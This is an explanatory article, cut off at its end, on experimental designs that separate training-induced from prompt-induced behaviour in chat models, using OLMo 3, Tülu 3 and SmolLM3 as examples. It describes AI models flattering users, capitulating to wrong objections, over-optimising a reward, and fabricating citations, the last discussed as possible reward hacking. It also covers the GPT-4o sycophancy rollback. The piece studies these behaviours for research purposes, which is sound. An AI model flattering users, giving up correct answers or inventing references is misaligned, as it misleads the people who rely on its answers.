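# Separating training-induced from prompt-induced behaviour in language models: the experimental designs and what each can show

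## How a chat model is trained and prompted

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and on the prompt, which is the text the model receives at the time of use. When a chat model agrees with a user who is wrong, training may have made agreement more likely across many kinds of conversation, or something in the wording of that particular prompt may have led to it. Researchers try to separate these influences by changing either the weights or the prompt while holding the other fixed. Judging their experiments requires knowing how each stage of training changes the weights and exactly what text the model receives.

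Papers usually write $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ produces the response $y$ to the prompt $x$. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in $y$, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. Training changes $\theta$, while users and the companies that deploy the model change $x$.

### From text predictor to chat model

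Developers build a chat model in stages and save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining mix of 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 3 models. The training objective (the quantity that training maximises or minimises) is the probability of the token that actually came next. This objective does not favour helpful answers over unhelpful ones. The model learns to continue whatever text it is given, and the web text it learns from includes many examples of people agreeing with each other.

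Mid-training keeps the next-token objective but switches to a smaller, more selective mix. Ettinger and colleagues used 100 billion tokens weighted toward mathematics, code and question answering, and deliberately included instruction data and "thinking traces", which are reasoning written out before an answer. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a mid-training stage that went further, training a model with three billion weights on four passes over 35 billion tokens of reasoning data already laid out in a chat format. The checkpoint that comes out of pretraining and any mid-training is called the base model. In both of these families, the base model has already been trained on conversational data, although its name suggests otherwise.

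Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model to reproduce given answers to given prompts. It minimises

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the given answer and $y_{<t}$ is everything in the answer before it. Hugging Face left the user's turns out of this sum, so that only the assistant's tokens served as targets. For Tülu 3, a second Allen Institute family, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, assembled about 939,000 prompts. They generally kept existing answers by people or by strong models and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write many of the rest. SFT involves no score and no rejected answer. Whatever habits the given answers have (their length, their warmth, how readily they side with the person asking) are part of what the model learns to imitate.

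### Preference optimisation

The next stage uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. Lambert and colleagues sampled four answers per prompt from different models and had GPT-4o rate each from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. They chose the answer with the highest mean rating and drew the rejected one at random from those with lower means. The honesty and truthfulness ratings should penalise telling a user something false, but because only the mean matters, the chosen answer can be less truthful than the rejected one.

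One way to use such pairs begins by fitting a reward model, a second network that gives each response a score $r(x,y)$. Fitting it maximises the average of $\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The gap between two scores thus stands for the odds that the judge prefers one response to the other. Training then adjusts the chat model to maximise

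$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\big].$$

The first term is the average reward over prompts $x$ from the training set $D$ and responses $y$ that the model itself samples. In the second term, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from the start of the stage ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for a model that chooses outputs). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own responses. It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they differ more. The positive number $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalises this divergence.

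This objective has an exact optimum. For a single prompt, the reward and the penalty combine into

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|x)\big), \qquad \pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ over all possible responses, the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\theta$, and a KL divergence is never negative, the best the model can do is to match $\pi^*$. In words, the ideal result of training is the old model with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

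Suppose the reference model sides with a mistaken user 20% of the time and otherwise corrects him, and the reward model scores siding one point higher. With $\beta = 0.5$, the odds of siding rise by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, and the probability goes from 20% to about 65%. With the same reward and $\beta = 2$, it reaches only 29%. The change in behaviour therefore depends on $\beta$ and the checkpoint from which the stage began, as well as on the reward. A response that the reference model would never produce keeps a probability of zero whatever its reward.

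Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Solving the formula for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log(\pi^*(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. Putting the model in training in the place of $\pi^*$, and the result into the reward model's fitting objective, yields the DPO loss:

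$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h_\theta(x,y_c) - \beta\, h_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

The quantity $h_\theta$ is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's current probability to its probability when the stage began. The loss falls as $h_\theta$ for the chosen response rises relative to $h_\theta$ for the rejected one. Both responses can therefore become less likely while the loss falls, provided the rejected one's probability shrinks by a larger factor. Because the pairs are fixed beforehand, plain DPO never scores what the model currently produces. Lambert and colleagues used a variant that divides each logarithm by the length of its response, to counter the known bias of human and model judges toward long answers. Hugging Face used another variant, anchored preference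 optimisation (APO). Neither team trained to the theoretical optimum (the final Tülu 3 recipe makes one pass over the pairs), so the formula for $\pi^*$ shows which way the objective pushes the model but does not predict where a given checkpoint ends up.

### Rewards that a program can check

The last stage in the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 pipelines is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In Tülu 3, RLVR keeps the objective with the KL penalty but replaces the reward model with a program that gives a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Lambert and colleagues used about 30,000 prompts, covering grade-school mathematics, harder mathematics, and instructions with checkable constraints, such as a required number of paragraphs. The model samples answers, the program scores them, and proximal policy optimisation adjusts the weights.

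No part of this reward concerns the user's opinion. It depends mainly on correctness, but the team also subtracted 10 points from any answer that failed to finish within the length limit. They then evaluated the 8-billion-weight model every 100 training steps and kept the checkpoint that performed best overall on a mathematics benchmark and an instruction-following benchmark. A released checkpoint therefore reflects the developers' selection as well as the training objective. Selection also affects other stages of training. For example, Ettinger and colleagues chose among SFT checkpoints partly by asking them informal test questions.

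### What the model reads

A chat window shows separate messages, but the model receives a single sequence of tokens. The sequence usually begins with a system prompt, where the deployer sets out a role, rules or a tone. The user often never sees this text. The user's message, or user turn, comes next. The chat template joins these parts with special tokens and role labels that mark where the system prompt, the user's turn and the assistant's turn begin. The model generates its answer from the assistant marker onwards. In a longer conversation, the prompt also includes the model's earlier answers.

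Templates can add text that the user didn't write. SmolLM3's template supplies a default system message when the user provides none, so an experimenter who tries to remove the system prompt by leaving it blank still gets the default one. The template also adds the date, the model's knowledge cut-off and the current reasoning mode. When reasoning is switched off, it begins the model's reply with an empty reasoning block. Developers also choose which template to train with. When Lambert and colleagues fine-tuned an early version of their model with five different templates, its average benchmark score ranged from 51.6 to 53.0. Base models may get no chat template. On a test of social behaviour, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) gave its base models a plain question-and-answer layout, so both the prompt text and the weights differed between the base models and the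 models trained from them.

Sampling settings determine how a model's probabilities are turned into text. Temperature $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales, so values below 1 favour the more likely tokens; at 0.6, a 60–40 split between two tokens becomes roughly 66–34. Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold. Hugging Face recommends a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 for SmolLM3, and Ettinger and colleagues used the same values in their evaluations. With settings like these, the same weights and prompt can produce different answers. Across three runs of each of 14 models, Ettinger and colleagues found an average standard deviation of about 1.5 points on one science benchmark and under 0.2 on a test of factual recall. A change of a point or two in how often a model agrees with its users may be due to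 chance alone.

### Drift, deference and capitulation

An output is locally rewarded when it earns approval or a high score in the exchange at hand, from a user, a rater or a reward model, whether or not it is accurate or does the user any good later. Three short cases:

- A user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks for confirmation. The model confirms it.
- A user asks for the year of a treaty. The model gives the year and then four paragraphs of background that no one requested.
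- A user shares a clumsy poem and asks for an honest opinion. The model calls it remarkable.

Drift toward such outputs is a change from one checkpoint to another in how often they occur under stated prompts, whatever its cause. If padding doubles between the SFT checkpoint and the DPO checkpoint, that is drift, whether it comes from the DPO loss, the particular preference pairs or the test prompt.

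The Great Wall and poem examples both show sycophancy, which means favouring the user's view or self-image over accuracy or candour. Researchers disagree about where in training sycophancy arises. Flattery and agreement can occur separately, and *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies only agreement. Agreement takes two forms, which require different prompts.

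Deference means moving an answer toward a view stated in the prompt. In one widely used test, which Yang and colleagues apply to each checkpoint, a user describes his background and beliefs and then asks which of two positions on politics, philosophy or language research the model supports. The score is the share of answers that match the user's beliefs. To tell whether a match is deference, an experimenter has to ask again without the biography, because the model might have picked the same side anyway.

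Capitulation means abandoning an answer already given when the user objects. Blank and colleagues measure it in two turns. The model answers a multiple-choice question correctly, the user objects with one of 11 challenges of varying force, and the researchers count how often the model switches to a wrong option. They use 1,000 questions that every model in the study answers correctly at first, so differences in knowledge do not affect the rate. Switching can also correct a mistake. Yang and colleagues call changes from right to wrong "regressive" and changes from wrong to right "progressive". A model that never changed its answer would make no regressive changes, but it would also never correct a mistake that a user pointed out.

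### Why the same three families keep appearing

To trace drift to a training stage, researchers need the checkpoints from before and after it. Explaining the drift also requires the stage's data and usually the code to rerun the stage with changes. Few developers publish all of this. Lambert and colleagues noted in November 2024 that none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking by user votes, had publicly available post-training data (the data for all training after the base model). OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 come with stage checkpoints, data and recipes, so most research on where these behaviours come from uses them. For *Answering in the User's Variety*, an October 2026 study, researchers downloaded the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 checkpoints without needing special permission and recorded the exact version of each.

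Each family still has a gap. Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, whose pretraining data are closed, so researchers cannot trace a habit already present in the base model to any text. Tülu 3's preference data also lack a record of which model wrote each answer, as Blank and colleagues found when they tried to work out how sycophantic those models had been.

OLMo 3 is the most complete of the three. Ettinger and colleagues release the data mixes for every stage, from pretraining on, along with the intermediate checkpoints. They cannot release the training history of the outside models that wrote many of the post-training answers. For example, in about half of the preference pairs for the 7-billion-weight chat model, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family wrote the chosen answer and a small one wrote the rejected answer. The Qwen3 developers do not disclose their pretraining data.

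Hugging Face's *SmolLM3 3B checkpoints* offers a checkpoint every 40,000 steps of pretraining and further ones from mid-training, SFT and APO. The post-training datasets were still "coming shortly" when the model launched in July 2025, though Yang and colleagues now count them as public. SmolLM3 has no reinforcement-learning stage to study. To make the final model, Hugging Face averaged several APO checkpoints, then blended the result with a mid-training checkpoint in proportions of 0.9 to 0.1 to restore performance on long texts. It released the averaged APO checkpoint but not the individual ones that went into it. Any difference in behaviour between the averaged APO checkpoint and the final model comes from blending the weights, not from further training.

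## What it means for training or a prompt to cause a behaviour

Saying that a training stage or a prompt caused a behaviour means that the behaviour would have been rarer or absent without it. Statisticians express such claims using potential outcomes, the results that would follow from each possible choice, including those nobody made. For a language model, the potential outcome $Y(w,p)$ is the rate of a behaviour when a model with weights $w$ answers a fixed set of questions under prompt $p$ at fixed sampling settings.

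An experimenter with two saved checkpoints can run each of them under each prompt as often as he likes, whereas a doctor can't observe the same patient on the same day both with and without a drug. But the experimenter can't measure how often the behaviour would occur with weights that nobody has produced, such as those that would exist if the developers had used a different reward. Someone would have to train the model again to find out.

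### Effects of weights, effects of prompts, and their interaction

Suppose a base model $w_0$ and a tuned model $w_1$ each answer factual questions under two prompts. Prompt $p_0$ contains only the question, and $p_1$ adds a line in which the user states a mistaken view. The behaviour is giving the mistaken answer. The rates below are invented.

| | Without the extra line | With the extra line |
|---|---|---|
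| Base model | 10% | 40% |
| Tuned model | 30% | 72% |

The extra line adds 30 points in the base model and 42 in the tuned model. Training adds 20 points without the line and 32 with it. Training and the line together add 62 points, although training alone adds 20 and the line alone adds 30. The 12 points left over are the interaction:

$$Y(w_1,p_1) - Y(w_1,p_0) - Y(w_0,p_1) + Y(w_0,p_0) = 72 - 30 - 40 + 10 = 12.$$

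The interaction disappears if we measure the effects in odds. The line raises the base model's odds from 1:9 to 2:3 and the tuned model's from 3:7 to 18:7, a factor of 6 in both cases. Training multiplies the odds by 27/7, or about 3.9, with or without the line. If we compare ratios of rates instead, the interaction is negative, because the line multiplies the base model's rate by 4 and the tuned model's by only 2.4.

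Training accounts for 20 points of the 62-point rise if we count it before the prompt, and 32 points if we count it after. On the log-odds scale, where the two effects are additive, training accounts for 43% of the total. More data wouldn't show which answer is right, because all three are calculated from the same four rates.

Epidemiologists have long dealt with this problem. In *A Tutorial on Interaction*, VanderWeele and Knol (2014) give lung cancer data in which the risk was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. The joint effect is about 3 percentage points more than the sum of the separate effects, but the joint risk ratio is 0.78 times the product of the separate ones. They point out that if both factors have any effect, they must interact on some scale, so it isn't very informative to report only that an interaction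 exists. They recommend choosing the scale to suit the purpose, and for public health they favour differences in risk, which measure the extra cases. A company deciding whether to release a model has the same reason to use percentage points, because they measure how many more users will get a wrong answer.

There is a separate reason to use odds when asking what training did to the model. If the reward objective has a KL penalty with weight $\beta$, and the reward gives every mistaken answer a fixed bonus $\delta$ whatever the prompt, then at the optimum training multiplies the odds of a mistaken answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$ under every prompt. With $\delta = 1.35\beta$ this factor is 3.9, which reproduces the table exactly. The 12-point interaction could therefore come from training that multiplied the odds by the same factor under both prompts, so it does not prove that the model learned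 to respond to the user's opinion in particular.

If a prompt has opposite effects on two models, no change of scale can remove the interaction. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) reports this pattern. The study put 900 questions to twelve checkpoints built on three base models, and measured how often they fabricated references with and without a request for citations. The request lowered the rate from 9.04% to 0.77% in base models and raised it from 34.18% to 73.70% in post-trained models, an interaction of 47.8 points. When Naboulsi added three more checkpoints, the interaction fell to 41.5 points, and one of the new checkpoints, a base model, fabricated more when asked for citations. The reversal of sign is therefore uncertain, but the large rise in the post-trained models is well supported, and Naboulsi bases the finding on that rise.

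Knol and VanderWeele (2012), in *Recommendations for presenting analyses of effect modification and interaction*, use "interaction" only when the causal effect of intervening on both factors is of interest. When only one intervention is of interest and its effect varies across groups, they call this effect modification. Naboulsi wrote the prompts but used the checkpoints as their developers released them, so the study directly shows that the effect of asking for citations differs between checkpoints. Attributing this difference to a particular part of training requires further assumptions about how the developers made the checkpoints.

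### Four claims and the comparison each one needs

Discussions of sycophancy and similar behaviours often slide between claims of very different strength. To keep them apart, it helps to write a training stage as a function,

$$w_1 = T(w_0, D, L, h, s),$$

where $w_0$ is the starting checkpoint, $D$ the data, $L$ the training objective, $h$ the settings (learning rate, number of steps and so on) and $s$ the random seed, which determines such things as the order of the data.

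| Claim | Comparison | What has to stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt moves the output | $Y(w,p_1)$ against $Y(w,p_0)$ | Weights, questions, sampling settings |
| Two checkpoints differ | $Y(w_1,p)$ against $Y(w_0,p)$ | The whole prompt, questions, sampling settings |
| A given stage caused the difference | The model with the stage against the model without it | Every other step in making the model |
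| The objective caused the difference | $T$ with objective $L$ against $T$ with another objective $L'$, averaged over seeds | Starting checkpoint, data, settings |

It is easiest to show that the prompt changes the output, because the test needs only one checkpoint and an outsider can run it even on a closed model. It is harder to show which feature of the prompt matters. A request for citations also invites a longer answer, and longer answers have more room for fabrication. Naboulsi therefore added a condition that asked for answers of similar length without asking for citations. The request for citations still raised fabrication by 28.4 points more than the length-matched request did, or by 12.6 points under the data-processing procedure that Naboulsi had registered in advance. These figures agree on the direction of the effect but leave its size fairly uncertain.

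A difference between two checkpoints is established only for the prompts used to measure it. *Represented but misread* (2026) measured models' sensitivity, meaning how well their answers distinguished the cases they were meant to distinguish, before and after post-training. Six of 18 comparisons showed a decrease that survived correction for multiple testing, but three of those six did not hold up under a different prompt. For one Qwen3 model judging newspaper segments, sensitivity fell by 0.65 with the original wording and rose by 0.04 when the question came before the text. Without making any measurement error, a researcher would have reported a robust loss using only the first prompt and no change using only the second.

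To show that a training stage caused a difference in behaviour, a researcher has to compare the trained model with the model that would exist without that stage. When a developer runs one stage on a saved checkpoint, that checkpoint is the model without the stage, since weights don't change by themselves. Comparing the two gives the effect of that run, unless the researcher has the wrong starting checkpoint or the developer also changed the weights in some other way, such as by blending in weights from another model. The comparison doesn't show whether the same recipe would have the same effect with another seed, which matters if the claim is about the recipe.

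Testing the claim about the objective usually requires new training runs. Researchers have to train again from $w_0$ with the same data and settings but a different objective $L'$, and repeat this several times because a single pair of runs could differ by chance. They also have to specify $L'$, because the effect depends on which objective is used for comparison. For example, an objective may make a model more sycophantic than training on random rewards would, but less sycophantic than training on raw user votes would.

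Data and objective are not always easy to separate. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a DPO dataset leaves the text unchanged but reverses which answers training favours. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it generates during training, so changing the reward soon changes those answers too. The experimenter can fix the prompts but not the answers, so the effect of the reward includes the effect of training on different answers.

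Naboulsi does not claim that the training objective caused the fabrication. We would expect this pattern if training rewarded answers that look well sourced, but a model that had simply learned to follow instructions would also supply citations when asked. Naboulsi concludes that settling the question requires an experiment that changes the reward during training, for instance by replacing it with a coin toss, which this study did not do.

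### What "the objective" can refer to

Even when an experiment isolates the objective, "the objective" can mean different things. It can mean the form of the loss, such as imitation in SFT, the comparison of pairs in DPO, or expected reward minus a KL penalty. It can also mean what the reward favours, such as correct answers or answers that users like, or how hard training optimises, which depends on $\beta$, the learning rate and when the developers stop training.

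DPO and penalised reinforcement learning have the same optimum if the reward model fits the same preference pairs perfectly, so in theory the form of the loss makes no difference to the result. In practice, training stops before the optimum, and the form can then affect the result. The same loss with the same reward can also produce a mild change or an extreme one, depending on $\beta$, as in the earlier example of a model that sided with mistaken users.

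The researcher Paul Christiano recalled that a team at OpenAI had accidentally over-optimised a model against a reward for positive sentiment, and its stories then ended up at a wedding party whatever text it was given to continue. The reward was not specifically for weddings, and with less optimisation the model would presumably have written stories that were merely cheerful.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that if training maximises reward with no KL penalty, the optimal model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. This happens even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They call this distribution collapse and attribute it to the form of the objective, which doesn't reward variety. They also distinguish two ways training can fail. The target distribution may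 not describe the behaviour people want, or training may not get close to the target. If a model flatters its users, the remedy depends on which failure occurred. If the problem was over-optimisation and the developer replaces the reward, the next model may exploit the new reward just as badly.

### If a prompt can produce the behaviour, was training needed?

A popular argument tries to get from prompting experiments to a conclusion about training. Laid out in steps, it runs:

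1. With a suitable prompt, the base model shows the behaviour about as often as the tuned model does without that prompt.
2. A prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so the base model's weights were already sufficient for the behaviour.
3. If they were already sufficient, the tuning stage did not have to add anything for the behaviour to occur.
4. Therefore tuning was not needed, and it did not cause the behaviour in the tuned model.

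The first premise is true in the invented table, where the base model errs 40% of the time with the extra line and the tuned model errs 30% of the time without it. But training raised the error rate by 20 points when the line was absent and by 32 points when it was present. The conclusion is false in this example, so the argument is invalid as it stands.

The work of Korbak and colleagues explains why a match between a prompted model and a tuned one is so uninformative. They observe that the formula for $\pi^*$, the optimum of penalised training, has the form of Bayes' rule. The original model supplies the prior, meaning the probabilities before any evidence arrives. To interpret the reward as evidence, they imagine an event $\mathcal{O}$, "this response is optimal", whose probability given a response is $e^{r}$ (they take rewards to be negative, so that this is a valid probability, and set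 $\beta = 1$). Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(y \mid x, \mathcal{O}) = \frac{P(\mathcal{O}\mid x,y)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}{P(\mathcal{O}\mid x)} = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)},$$

which is the optimum of the training objective. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof with $\beta$ written out. Ideal training thus gives the distribution that the original model would have if one could condition it on its answers being good ones.

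Korbak and colleagues note that one can reach the same distribution without touching the weights, by changing how the model generates text. The simplest such method is to sample from the original model and discard unacceptable responses. A prompt is another way to condition a model. Suppose a base model's probabilities behave like a consistent distribution over whole documents, and let $s$ be an added piece of prompt. For two possible responses $a$ and $b$,

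$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x,s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x,s)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x)} \times \frac{P(s \mid x,a)}{P(s \mid x,b)}.$$

The last factor measures how much more typical the added text is of documents that contain $a$ than of documents that contain $b$. Training multiplies the same odds by $e^{(r(x,a)-r(x,b))/\beta}$. If the two factors agree for every pair of responses, the prompted base model and the tuned model have the same output distribution, and no test of their outputs could distinguish them. But a user who typed $x$ alone would still get different answers from the two sets of weights, because of the training.

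It is less clear how far this applies to real models. Korbak and colleagues call their account preliminary and concede that a network may not be able to represent the target distribution. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. The penalty in the formula may therefore not be what keeps a given model close to its starting point. The equivalence shows that a prompt and training can have the same effect, but not that every trained model has a prompt that would match it.

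The argument's second premise has a separate weakness. A language model gives every token a probability above zero, so its weights are "sufficient" for any text, including text it would almost never produce. A useful account has to include how likely the behaviour was and how much prompting it took.

Mathematical reasoning is a good test because the prompting involved is tiny. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) supplied the first two tokens of a base model's response and let it write the rest, a technique called prefilling. For the 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 base model, the cue was a full stop with two line breaks, followed by "Okay". It raised accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a model trained with reinforcement learning directly from the same base. Such cues add no information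 about the problem. Wang and colleagues also found them without using correct answers, by picking openings that the model was already likely to use and that led to consistent results.

Wang and colleagues then looked at what reinforcement learning had changed. One can split the probability of a response into the probability of its opening $c$ and that of the continuation $y$:

$$\pi_\theta(c,y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(c \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x,c).$$

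In the paper's own training runs, the probability of the OLMo cue rose from 0.14 to 0.65, and the predictions of the base and trained models differed most at the first two positions. After that, the models largely agreed when given the same preceding text. When the base model continued an opening written by the trained model, it reached the trained model's accuracy. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have mostly taught the model to start its answers in a way that leads to reasoning. This supports a modest version of the argument, in which reinforcement learning did not create the ability to reason. It contradicts the argument's final step, because reinforcement learning did cause the model to reason more often when given an ordinary question.

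A prompt can work because of earlier training. In OLMo 3's mid-training data, 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces opened with "Okay". To test whether such associations make a cue effective, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a mid-training mix of 10 billion tokens and retrained from the same checkpoint with the same recipe, data order and seed. With "Chicken" as the opening, accuracy was 2.4% after training on the original mix and 37.2% after training on the edited one. They also replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the data, which raised accuracy with the prompt instruction "Think duck duck goose" from 6% to 17%, about as high as with the usual phrase. Researchers who attribute a behaviour to the prompt instead of training may therefore have ruled out only the later stage of training.

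Surprisingly, "Okay" still worked as a supplied opening after it was removed from the mid-training data, probably because it already helped before mid-training began. Removing it did make the model very unlikely to produce that opening itself. So the data that give a cue its effect can differ from the data that make the model use it.

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) compared fine-tuning a model to hold a belief with putting that belief in the prompt, as a sentence, as a persona description, or with 8 to 32 of the training examples added. Prompts reproduced fine-tuning's effects on behaviour in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. In the other two, both involving Qwen3-8B, only fine-tuning produced the effect. A stronger prompt might have worked there, so these results don't prove that training was necessary.

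The same researchers found that trained beliefs survived a change of prompt. The prompt used in training described the model as an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. With no system prompt, or with a standard assistant prompt, the model still chose the trained belief more often than chance in all 30 combinations tested, although the shift was 44–88% as large as under the training prompt. Unlike the effect of a prompt, which ends when the prompt is deleted, the effect of training stays in the weights and can appear under prompts quite unlike those used in training, as happened with mentions of goblins in OpenAI's models.

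### Mode collapse and the training method that wasn't used

Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (janus, November 2022) described mode collapse, a drastic loss of variety, in OpenAI's text-davinci-002. Its original title ended in "due to RLHF". RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model against a reward model fitted to people's preferences. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave almost the same answer every time, often with more than 99% probability on each token. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while the older base model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, slightly favouring 42.

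OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with a method it called FeedME, not with RLHF. FeedME is supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model outputs that human raters had given 7 out of 7. In a correction, janus admitted to having discussed the model's behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over months without anyone objecting. The mistake was understandable, because OpenAI had described these models as InstructGPT, the name it also used for models trained with RLHF, and mentioned the difference in a side note. RLHF also struck janus as a "likely and potentially satisfying explanation", because next-token prediction rewards a model for spreading its probability over everything plausible, while reinforcement learning tends to concentrate it.

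Much of the post holds up when checked against the four claims. The prompt did affect the output, since text-davinci-002's random numbers became much more evenly spread when janus made it imitate a Python interpreter. The two checkpoints, davinci and text-davinci-002, also differed under the prompts shown. But OpenAI probably didn't make text-davinci-002 from davinci. *Mysteries of mode collapse* names code-davinci-002 as the likelier base in a footnote, and adds that its random numbers were usually similar to davinci's. That similarity partly restores the support for inferring that something in later training caused the collapse. The only support for attributing the collapse to the RLHF objective was that the explanation was plausible.

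RLHF might still have contributed indirectly. In the comments on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a reader reported asking Jan Leike of OpenAI which models had written the highly rated samples. Leike answered that they came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. The reader suggested that if some of those earlier models had gone through RLHF, fine-tuning on their samples might merely have "cloned" their behaviour. The reward would then have influenced text-davinci-002 through its training data, even though its own training used no reward. Nobody in the discussion knew how the earlier models had been trained, so nobody could test this.

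OpenAI later released text-davinci-003, which it did train with RLHF. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a post from March 2023, compared it with text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002. The RLHF model did not show the collapse onto 97, and across four prompts the base model did not consistently have the most varied predictions. The post also gives a theoretical reason why RLHF shouldn't cause collapse, although theory had earlier been used to explain why it should. RLHF includes a KL penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, and ordinary fine-tuning usually has none.

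A commenter who had written a lot of poetry with these models was unconvinced. In his experience, text-davinci-003 was much less varied than text-davinci-002, and he suspected that the spread of next-token probabilities was the wrong measure. A model could have many choices of word at each step and still end every story at a wedding. He seems right about the measure, which means that "mode collapse" was not one behaviour with one rate. In any case, comparing two released models could not isolate the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI had not disclosed what else differed between them. Another commenter proposed training various models with different methods on known data, which could isolate it.

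### The GPT-4o rollback

Developers have access to every checkpoint and reward, but they still can't always tell which of their changes caused a behaviour. OpenAI finished releasing an update to its GPT-4o model in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. Users found the new version too flattering, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025), gave essentially one cause: the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was less definite. The update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".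 It called this an early assessment and wrote only that each change "may have played a part".

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt "to mitigate much of the negative impact quickly", and on Monday it began restoring the earlier model. If the new prompt reduced the flattery, then the prompt affected the output of the problematic weights. That would not show that the old prompt had caused the flattery, because a new prompt can offset a behaviour that came from training. OpenAI published no rates of sycophancy before and after the prompt change, so outsiders can't tell how well it worked.

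OpenAI's own account makes it hard to doubt that the two versions of the model differed, though that account also gives no measurements under fixed prompts. OpenAI's tests before release had generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on deployment tracked sycophancy. The update as a whole is a credible cause, because the behaviour appeared with it and OpenAI could compare the updated model with the version it replaced. Memory complicates this attribution, because OpenAI had seen cases in which a user's stored memories made sycophancy worse, which would be an effect of what the model reads as well as of its weights.

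Neither account isolates the effect of the thumbs-up reward. OpenAI had tested the changes separately and each had looked beneficial, but it was not tracking sycophancy, so those results can't rule out that one of the changes increased it. Even if each change had only a small effect alone, their combined effect could have been large. Suppose a model flatters 5% of the time, and each of three changes doubles the odds of flattery. Any one of them alone raises the rate to 9.5%, which a team might well overlook. All three together raise it to about 30%, an increase almost twice the sum of the separate increases, even though the changes don't interact on the odds scale.

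With three changes, there are eight possible versions of the model. Testing the old model, each change alone and the full package covers five. The versions most informative about the thumbs-up signal would be the full update with only that signal removed and the old recipe with only that signal added, each trained several times and tested for flattery under the same system prompt. But adding a reward changes both what the combined reward favours and how much weight the main signal carries within it. OpenAI's explanation relies on both effects. To separate them, it would also have to train a version in which the main signal is weaker but nothing takes its place.

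## Prompt and system-prompt ablations

In a prompt ablation, the experimenter keeps the model's weights fixed, removes, adds or replaces one component of the prompt, and compares how often a behaviour occurs with and without the change. OpenAI made a similar change outside a controlled experiment on 27 April 2025, when it rewrote GPT-4o's system prompt and initially left the weights alone. The method requires no training, so it takes little compute, and outsiders can use it on any model whose prompt they control.

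### How to run one
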